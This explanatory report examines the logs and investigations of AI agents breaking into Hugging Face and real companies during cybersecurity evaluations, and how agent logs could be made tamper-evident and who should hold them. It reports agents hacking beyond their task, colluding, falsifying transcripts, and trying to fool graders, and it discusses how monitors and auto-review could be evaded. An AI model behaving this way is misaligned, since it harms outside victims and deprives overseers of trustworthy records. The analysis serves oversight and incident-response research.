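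1. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox.
2. It matched the entries to the commands that the agents had run.
3. It compared these with its own platform logs, especially those from the servers that process datasets.
4. It used openly available models to decode most of the material that the agents had disguised.

The resulting record covers about 17,600 actions, in roughly 6,280 groups, from July 9 to July 13. It begins two days before the first data left Hugging Face's servers, so the sandbox logs recorded a stage of the attack that the company could not have reconstructed from its platform logs alone. According to noze, 44% of the actions took place on July 11.

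Most of the actions failed. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's explanation that the thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked. An analyst reading the log from the beginning would have had trouble telling which of the many odd requests mattered until one succeeded.

The logs were also hard to analyze. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that decoding the agents' messages recovered the rest. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack material. It then switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen logins inside the company.

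The reconstruction is good evidence of what happened to Hugging Face, but the logs from the outside sandbox are less reliable than the platform logs. The agents had administrator rights on the sandbox and could have deleted or changed its logs. Hugging Face was fortunate that the agents left so much behind and that it could reach the machine. The most trustworthy entries are those that also appear in the platform logs, which Hugging Face kept itself.

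The logs were also a poor guide to how many intruders there were. Hugging Face's account refers to "the agent", as though there were one attacker, but an investigation on the side the agents came from found hundreds.

### What the agents' transcripts add

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what METR and Redwood Research found when they studied the agents during six days at OpenAI. They worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning.

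The roughly 1,200 agents on the board sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat, and because they tended to help other agents. This is external steering by peers, as in Vaid's experiments, and the evidence for it was in the agents' messages and reasoning. Hugging Face could see in its logs that a stolen login was being used, but not the discussion that led an agent to use it.

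The two sides also reached different conclusions about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, which fits the five datasets they accessed. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for a legitimate solution. Hugging Face's inference therefore seems to have identified the wrong motive, or at least the less important one, even though the files an intruder opens are a reasonable guide to its aims.

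The conclusion about motive is less certain than the message count, because AI agents did most of the transcript reading. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the researchers could check only selected passages themselves. Their analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. In one case, an agent described a deceptive action at Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive.

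Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. A firm that uses a model to investigate agents running on the same model risks correlated errors, since the investigator may find the same excuses convincing. A second reading by a different company's model would help, but the firm would have to share the transcripts with that company or find a suitable open-weight model.

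### Missing and falsified records

The transcripts were detailed, but most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because OpenAI's system sometimes reset an agent's container and lost the latest entries. The researchers took 100 messages from the board, looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A log kept outside the container, like the one Anthropic's engineers built after losing sessions, should survive such resets.

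The transcripts also had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the order of events. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls so that they could check their method. The reconstructed timeline was good enough to follow the growth of the attack over hours, but it would be a poor basis for matching a single action to an entry in Hugging Face's logs.

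Agents could have edited or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because a day earlier they had gained control of the computer cluster that ran the package store. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do so and every attempt to delete messages that the researchers saw had failed. But the investigation covered events only up to July 13, so the researchers could not examine what the agents did on July 19.

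Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests and saw no agent use falsification to hide a larger operation. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their search missed at least one known case and more careful falsification would be harder to detect.

OpenAI describes the tampering differently. It acknowledges that models tried to alter their outputs and message logs, but states that none of the attempts it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The two accounts could both be true in several ways:

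- OpenAI's monitors may read a different log from the transcripts that it gave the researchers.
- OpenAI may not count a false tool result as a change to the log, if the log correctly stored the false result that came back.
- OpenAI may not have observed all the cases that the researchers found.

Neither text shows which of these is right. The explanation for graders may be simpler because, according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not use a model to check transcripts for cheating, so there was no such check for a falsified transcript to mislead.

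The more important question is which record OpenAI's monitors read. If they read the same transcripts as the researchers, some of the tool results they rely on were false, and OpenAI would need to check those results against records outside the agents' reach. If they read a more reliable log, outside investigators should ask for that log next time. OpenAI could resolve this by naming the record and comparing it with the 96 transcripts in which the researchers found clear falsification.

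Agents were much less careful with their reasoning than with their transcripts of actions. OpenAI and the independent researchers both found that the agents wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer and seemed to assume that it would not read their reasoning. This supports monitoring the reasoning, but only for models that have not learned to expect a monitor to read it.

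### Tests made with hindsight

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Both judgements were made after the incident.

The paging result is plausible. The first data left Hugging Face early on July 11, so the page would have come by early July 10. By then, agents had already reached the internet, started a new message board and broken out of a sandbox, and many had written about their plans. OpenAI doesn't say which event would have set off the alert.

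A test like this can show that the evidence was in the record and that a monitor can recognise it, so it helps distinguish a lack of monitoring from a lack of evidence. If the monitor had found nothing even with hindsight, OpenAI would have needed different records or a much better monitor.

The test is little evidence of how the monitor performs on an ordinary day. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't describe the method. With tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, even a 1% rate would mean hundreds of false alarms. Cheating is also common in training and testing, and staff who receive many correct alerts about minor cheating may overlook one about a break-in. OpenAI reports that its production classifiers would have flagged ExploitGym responses too, but hacking is the assigned task in ExploitGym, so those flags wouldn't distinguish a break-in from the test itself.

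The monitor's designers also knew what they were looking for. OpenAI says hindsight made its retrospective reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour, but doesn't say how much it helped the live monitor. A monitor adjusted to find agents that leave notes in a package store might miss agents that cooperate in other ways.

Replaying old transcripts also doesn't show how agents would have adapted to denials. If auto-review had denied an early action, the rest of the transcript would have been different, and the agent might have found a request that the reviewer approved. Suppose the reviewer misses one dangerous action in ten, its misses are independent, and an agent must stop after three denials. The chance that the agent gets at least one dangerous action through in three attempts is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With hundreds of agents trying and sharing what works, some would almost certainly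 succeed.

OpenAI's new 30-minute pause rule would probably have stopped the run that staff let continue on June 27. A replay can't test how staff would have responded under the rule, because anyone reading the alert now already knows the outcome.

A stronger test would run the monitor, with its settings fixed in advance, on all agent activity over several ordinary weeks so that OpenAI could count the false alarms. It would also include incidents that the monitor's designers had not studied. Anthropic's transcripts from the same year would be good candidates.

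### Anthropic's review of old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

This incident had a different cause from OpenAI's. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. While looking for a fictional target, Claude came across real systems and attacked them.

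The earliest of these intrusions took place in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and found all three incidents by the next day, in transcripts that had contained the evidence for up to three months. It notified the organisations on July 27, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's earlier practice of reading only a sample was a poor way to find something this rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time.

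In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs against this company, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued. A live monitor of the reasoning could have raised an alert at that point.

The second case would have been harder for such a monitor. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public registry. Early on, it reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation. A monitor with the same false information might have accepted that conclusion. A log of the network connections could have revealed the mistake, since a supposedly closed environment should not have been contacting a public registry.

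PyPI's security systems recognised the package as harmful and removed it after about an hour, which did not require knowing that an AI agent had published it. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Only Anthropic had the transcript showing where the package came from.

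In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the target as real. Scanning on that scale is conspicuous in a network log, so an alert like the one OpenAI received on June 27 could have come before the break-in.

All three cases began with a false belief, which limits what a monitor can find by looking for bad intentions. OpenAI's agents often wrote that they were breaking the rules, but for most of each run, Claude's reasoning described an exercise it had permission to carry out. To recognise the danger, a monitor needed both that reasoning and a fact about the environment that was missing from Claude's instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked the internet access before the tests began, monitored the evaluation logs live, and reviewed the transcripts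 or network logs more thoroughly.

The same mistake could affect a later review. Anthropic had earlier been wrong about which environments allowed internet access, and it searched only the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search would have missed any run that Anthropic wrongly excluded. Reviewers can check for such errors in network logs, which record which environments actually connected to the internet.

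## Who should hold the logs

OpenAI and Anthropic found the fullest evidence about their agents' break-ins in their own files, and each company decided what to search and what to publish. Anyone who holds a log can alter it, delete it or refuse to show it. Cryptography can expose an alteration but cannot force the holder to hand over the log, so the choice of holder still matters.

### What a tamper-evident log can prove

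A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same one. A hash chain uses this property to tie each log entry to everything before it. If m_i is entry number i and H is the hash function, then:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), m_i)

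The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. Suppose a firm's log of our coding agent has three entries, and someone later rewrites the second to hide the deletion of the failing test. (The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters. Real ones often have 64.)

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the change | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent runs the tests | 7c1e | Agent runs the tests | 7c1e |
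| 2 | Agent deletes the login test | b930 | Agent edits the login test | 4ad2 |
| 3 | Agent opens a pull request | 05f8 | Agent opens a pull request | e61b |

Nobody edited the third entry, but its hash changed because the calculation includes the second entry's hash. A reader who knows that the last hash used to be 05f8 can tell that something earlier has changed.

A reader can detect a rewritten log entry only if they received the log's hash before the change. Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite an entry and recalculate every hash, and the new chain will be consistent. The firm could make such changes detectable by sending its latest hash to an outside party every few minutes. The outside party only has to store the hash and learns nothing about the log's contents. Entries written since the last hash was sent could still be changed without detection. A dishonest firm could also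 keep two versions of its log and send different hashes to different outsiders, who would notice only if they compared them.

Checking a single entry in a long chain is slow, because the reader has to recalculate every later hash. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter:

1. The firm hashes each entry.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves their number.
3. It repeats the second step until one hash remains, called the root.

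A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries takes 20 rounds of pairing. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the firm supplies the entry and one neighbouring hash from each round. The reader combines the entry with these 20 hashes and checks that the result matches the root. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 640 bytes.

The firm could therefore prove to GitHub that its log contained a certain upload without revealing the other million entries. But the firm would also choose which entries to reveal, and a valid proof for one entry would not reveal an incriminating entry next to it.

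Both structures protect false entries as well as true ones. For example, a hash chain would have preserved the false output in a transcript that Wijk and colleagues examined. The agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had secretly substituted another command.

Missing entries are just as difficult. If a container resets before its latest entries reach the chain, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Numbering entries at the source would expose a gap when one gets lost on the way, but it wouldn't reveal an action that no software recorded. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat observability tools as "security-critical infrastructure" because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence. This applies at least as much to the software that writes the entries as to where they are stored.

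### Five ways to arrange custody

| Holder | What it can see | What it might want to hide | Cost in privacy | If it fails or is sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The task, the tool calls and their effects on its machines | Harm its agent did to others, or careless permissions | Exposes employees to their employer, but adds no outside copy | The logs may disappear or pass to a buyer |
| Provider | Requests, replies and reasoning, across many customers | Faults in its models and safeguards, and trade secrets | Puts many firms' data in one place | All its customers' records are at risk together |
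| Service operator | Requests that reached it, and their results | Weak security or a slow response | Adds little, because it needs most of these records anyway | Only that service's part of the record is lost |
| Independent custodian | Whatever the others send | Its own lapses, or findings that would upset its funders | Adds a copy, and a target for thieves | Depositors need a second copy and a right to take theirs back |
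| Split custody | The whole record, but only if enough holders cooperate | Each holder can withhold its own part | Low if no holder can read the logs alone | The others can recover the record if the split allows for a loss |

The deployer has a strong reason to investigate when it is the victim, such as when planted text leads its agent to post a database password. Its interest changes when its agent has damaged somebody else's system, because the agent's log could then support a claim against the deployer. In July 2026 OpenAI was both deployer and provider, so no second company had a copy of the agents' reasoning.

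A provider may withhold information even if it isn't trying to hide misconduct. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved in the attack. That context could help explain the agents' behaviour, but outsiders can't judge how much.

Service operators are useful log holders because their interests often differ from those of the company whose agent visited them. Hugging Face had good reason to disclose the break-in, whoever was behind it. But an operator might prefer not to disclose an attack that its own poor security made possible.

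An independent custodian has no agent of its own to defend, but attackers could steal its logs. METR, which handles confidential material from AI companies but is not a log custodian, reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A custodian with transcripts from hundreds of firms would be a much more attractive target. It would also need money, and if the firms depositing logs funded it, it might hesitate to embarrass them.

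Split custody can reduce the risks of loss and theft together. Suppose the firm encrypts its logs and divides the key into three shares, so that any two can rebuild it and one alone reveals nothing. The firm, the provider and a custodian each keep a share. If each has a 5% chance of losing its share, independently of the others, the chance that at least two shares are lost is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

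The same calculation gives the chance that a thief obtains two shares, if each holder has a 5% chance of being robbed. With a single holder of the whole key, each risk would be 5%. The benefit depends on keeping the holders separate. If the provider bought the custodian, it would hold two shares and could read all the logs by itself. More than one party also needs to keep a copy of the encrypted logs, because whoever has the only copy can delete it without a key.

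### Visibility and the concentration of power

In 2024, Chan and colleagues considered how much society should know about agents and who should collect that information. They use "deployer" to mean a company that runs an agent, or the model behind it, and serves it to users, so much of their argument concerns model providers.

A company that already handles an agent's inputs and outputs could conveniently keep its logs. Investigators could use them to trace harm back to a user's choices. The company would have to keep some logs after the agent stops running, because the agent's effects may appear late or the user may start a second agent with the first one's memory.

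The main argument against this arrangement, also from Chan and colleagues, is that a government or company could use the logs for surveillance unrelated to safety. As agents take over more of what people do, records of their activity reveal more about those people. An agent's activity may also be easier to monitor than a person's, because so much of it passes through a few companies.

People can avoid these companies by downloading a model and running it themselves, which Chan and colleagues call decentralised deployment. Companies that rent out computing hardware could extend oversight to these users by asking large customers to prove that they keep logs or identify their agents. But a handful of companies dominate that market too, and watching all their customers would come close to watching much of society, which would give those companies even more power.

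They propose to remedy this by limiting the detail and quantity of the records an investigator can access. The investigator might receive only totals, records without names, or records that identify people. Access could cover every record, the results of an approved search, or particular records for which the investigator has shown a compelling need. They suggest that a third party could decide whether to release names. They cite the US commodities regulator, which collects identifying information about traders above a certain size.

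Another option is a data trust, in which representatives of the users decide who may see the data. Chan and colleagues favour exploring voluntary standards before mandatory ones, and suggest that courts and regulators could be more lenient with users who follow them. They do not call for any of these measures to be adopted immediately.

Part of the case for collecting logs at the big providers has weakened since 2024. Chan and colleagues expected then that those companies would cover a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. By July 2026 Hugging Face could analyse a complicated attack with a model that anyone can download. Attackers can also download that model and run it themselves, in which case no provider would have logs of their activity.

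Oversight through hardware companies can lead investigators to the wrong party. In the Hugging Face attack, checking who was paying for the agents' outside sandbox would have identified another victim.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion and want more pooling of records. A commenter on Wijk and colleagues' post about their findings argued that reading each agent's reasoning separately will not reveal coordination, and that defenders need data from every system the agents can reach, possibly including other companies' systems. Whoever assembled that data would have the power that Chan and colleagues feared. The July incident only weakly supports assembling it, since the two companies made the connection by comparing a few logins, a hostname and an account name, which they could have done without merging their logs.

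### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, and systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices. Our coding agent would usually fall outside both groups.

In the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A software firm that sells a recruitment agent built on Claude would normally be the agent's provider, even though Anthropic runs the model.

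| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Whoever builds the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | The system's provider | Keep the logs for at least six months, if they are under its control |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer | Keep the logs for at least six months, if they are under its control |

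*Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, states that these logs should help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, follow its performance after it goes on the market, and monitor it in use. None of these purposes requires a tamper-evident log.

Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* both require the period to suit the system's purpose and allow other laws to change it, especially those on personal data. Anthropic's review in July 2026 found intrusions dating back to April, which six months of logs would have covered but the 30-day default for Claude Code's local transcripts would not. GitHub keeps agent activity viewable for 180 days, slightly less than six months, so a deployer that relied on it for a high-risk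 system would need its own copy.

The phrase "under their control" matters more than the number of months. Suppose a bank uses the recruitment agent, the software firm stores its tool calls, and Anthropic holds the agent's full reasoning. The bank and the software firm must each keep the logs they control, but on a plain reading, neither has to obtain the reasoning from Anthropic, even though it may be the best evidence of why the agent rejected an applicant. The wording also gives companies a reason to avoid taking control of logs that might embarrass them.

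Article 26 does require companies to share some information with each other. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This provision doesn't mention the owner of an outside system that the agent has broken into.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Until then, how long a European firm keeps its agents' logs depends mainly on its contracts and on other laws.

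### A court order to keep deleted chats

A court can make a company keep records that it had promised to delete. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have erased, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, who wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles.

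The order affected a huge number of people who had no part in the lawsuit. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended in late September 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already saved.

The publishers had a reasonable argument, since evidence can't be recovered once OpenAI deletes it. But the users had relied on a deletion promise that turned out to depend on a dispute between other parties. The same could happen to agent transcripts, which often contain more sensitive material than chats. Leaving logs with a provider that serves millions of customers carries this risk because one lawsuit can affect all of their logs. A firm that keeps its own logs can also receive a preservation order, but normally only in a dispute of its own.

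Removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain, so the firm can store the text of each entry separately and put only the text's hash in the chain. It can then delete the text and leave the hash. Someone might guess a short secret, such as a password, from its hash, so the firm should add a long random number to the text before hashing it and delete the number along with the text. A later reader could tell that an entry had existed and where it stood in the sequence, but not what it contained.

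### What the investigators at OpenAI could reach

On July 28, 2026, METR published a list of what independent researchers need after an incident like the Hugging Face attack. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI the next day, so the list is a fair standard for judging the access it received. The left column is based on The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

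| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning, which OpenAI selected with keyword searches |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
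| The ability to search training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided it several times. The original plan allowed two days at the company's offices. After the investigators raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits.

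The extra visits changed what they found. For the first two, they had about 285 transcripts. On the third, they received another 1,196, some of which they already had. They then learned that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages, which they had taken to mean a phase of a project, was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. A report written after two days would probably have misdescribed how the agents organised themselves.

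OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and the parties agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had requested the one about whether the benchmark's design contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked, the agents' use of message boards since May, or their attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13.

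Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. They state on the first page that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This gives readers some assurance about the seven questions the investigators asked, but it doesn't cover what they would have learned by asking others.

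METR (2025) worked under stricter terms in an earlier review of OpenAI's safety tests, when it was bound by a nondisclosure agreement and needed the company's approval for its post. The terms were more open for its review of an Anthropic risk report. METR (2025) publicly assessed the company's redactions and found them justified on balance, so readers at least had an outsider's judgement of what had been removed.

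### The criticism and METR's defence

Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked OpenAI to release the logs. When it did not, Casar (2026) wrote in a letter that "six days of supervised access is not public release". He also complained that OpenAI had not answered several questions, including one about reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests.

A week later, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected in a letter that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week. The agreed dates covered 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven, so the complaint about the data is fair in substance. The letter also cites nearly 20,000 posts, discovered after the investigation, as a sign that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

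Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose an episode in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board. If so, that is a strong argument against leaving all the evidence with the company that ran the agents. The posts were on somebody else's website, where outsiders could find them without asking OpenAI.

The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the terms to a plane-crash inquiry in which the wreckage is gone and the investigators have only days to read the records. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that a regulator should be able to compel AI companies to hand over evidence. Kahn also asks why OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the agents' logs. The investigators' own estimate covers only activity on the message board.

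Several commenters on the investigators' post objected more generally that OpenAI could edit the report and could decline to invite the same investigators next time. Those who want to return have a reason to be gentle even if nobody asks them to.

Wijk and colleagues had largely anticipated this. They took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models. They praised the company for bringing them in while its own inquiry was still running and for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They also acknowledged that the thought that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

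The investigators deserve credit for that admission, but it also confirms part of the criticism. The published findings were damaging to OpenAI, so its right to edit plainly did not turn the report into publicity. However, the investigators say OpenAI's feedback led to changes in emphasis and tone, and readers cannot assess the effect of those changes. The feared loss of access has not happened so far. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new vulnerabilities.

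A legal right of access would let a regulator see the logs without an invitation. But a regulator that can demand any transcript can read a great deal about people who did nothing wrong, which is the problem that worried Chan and colleagues. Their limits on detail and quantity could apply here. After the July attack, for example, a regulator might have received the transcripts that mentioned Hugging Face's web address, and would have needed further approval to see anything else.

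### Auditors that the companies hire

In the United States, outside access still rests on agreement. Six companies agreed in 2026 to hire outside auditors.

An auditor who visits regularly could check whether past log entries have been changed, which METR could not do in six days after the event. The company could deposit the log's root hash with the auditor every day, and the auditor could later pick entries at random and ask for proof that they were in the log when the hash was deposited. This would make it risky to rewrite the log after an incident. It would not show whether the log was complete, so the auditor would also need to trigger some known events and check that they appear.

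The company would still choose and pay the auditor. The arrangement would be more convincing if the auditor decided which logs to sample and could publish its conclusions without the company's approval.

### Why Hugging Face used its own model

Access to a log is of little use to someone who can't analyse it. When Hugging Face submitted its attack logs to commercial models, the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked the requests.

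Safeguards against hacking also interfered with the analysis by investigators at OpenAI, until OpenAI let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards. They could do this because they were working with the model's owner. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and says it finished in hours work that would usually take days.

If Hugging Face had used a provider's service, another company would have received a copy of the attack data and the stolen credentials. If it had chosen one of OpenAI's models, it would unknowingly have sent its evidence to the company whose agents had broken in.

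Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models and has shared its experience with the providers. Providers could instead approve known incident responders in advance, but defenders would still have to send their logs to the provider.

Smaller firms may struggle to follow the advice. A reader of the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for a company without expensive hardware, but the disclosure includes no test that would answer this. Larger investigations cost far more. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, free of charge, in six days. A regulator or custodian examining logs on that scale without the company's help would need other funding.
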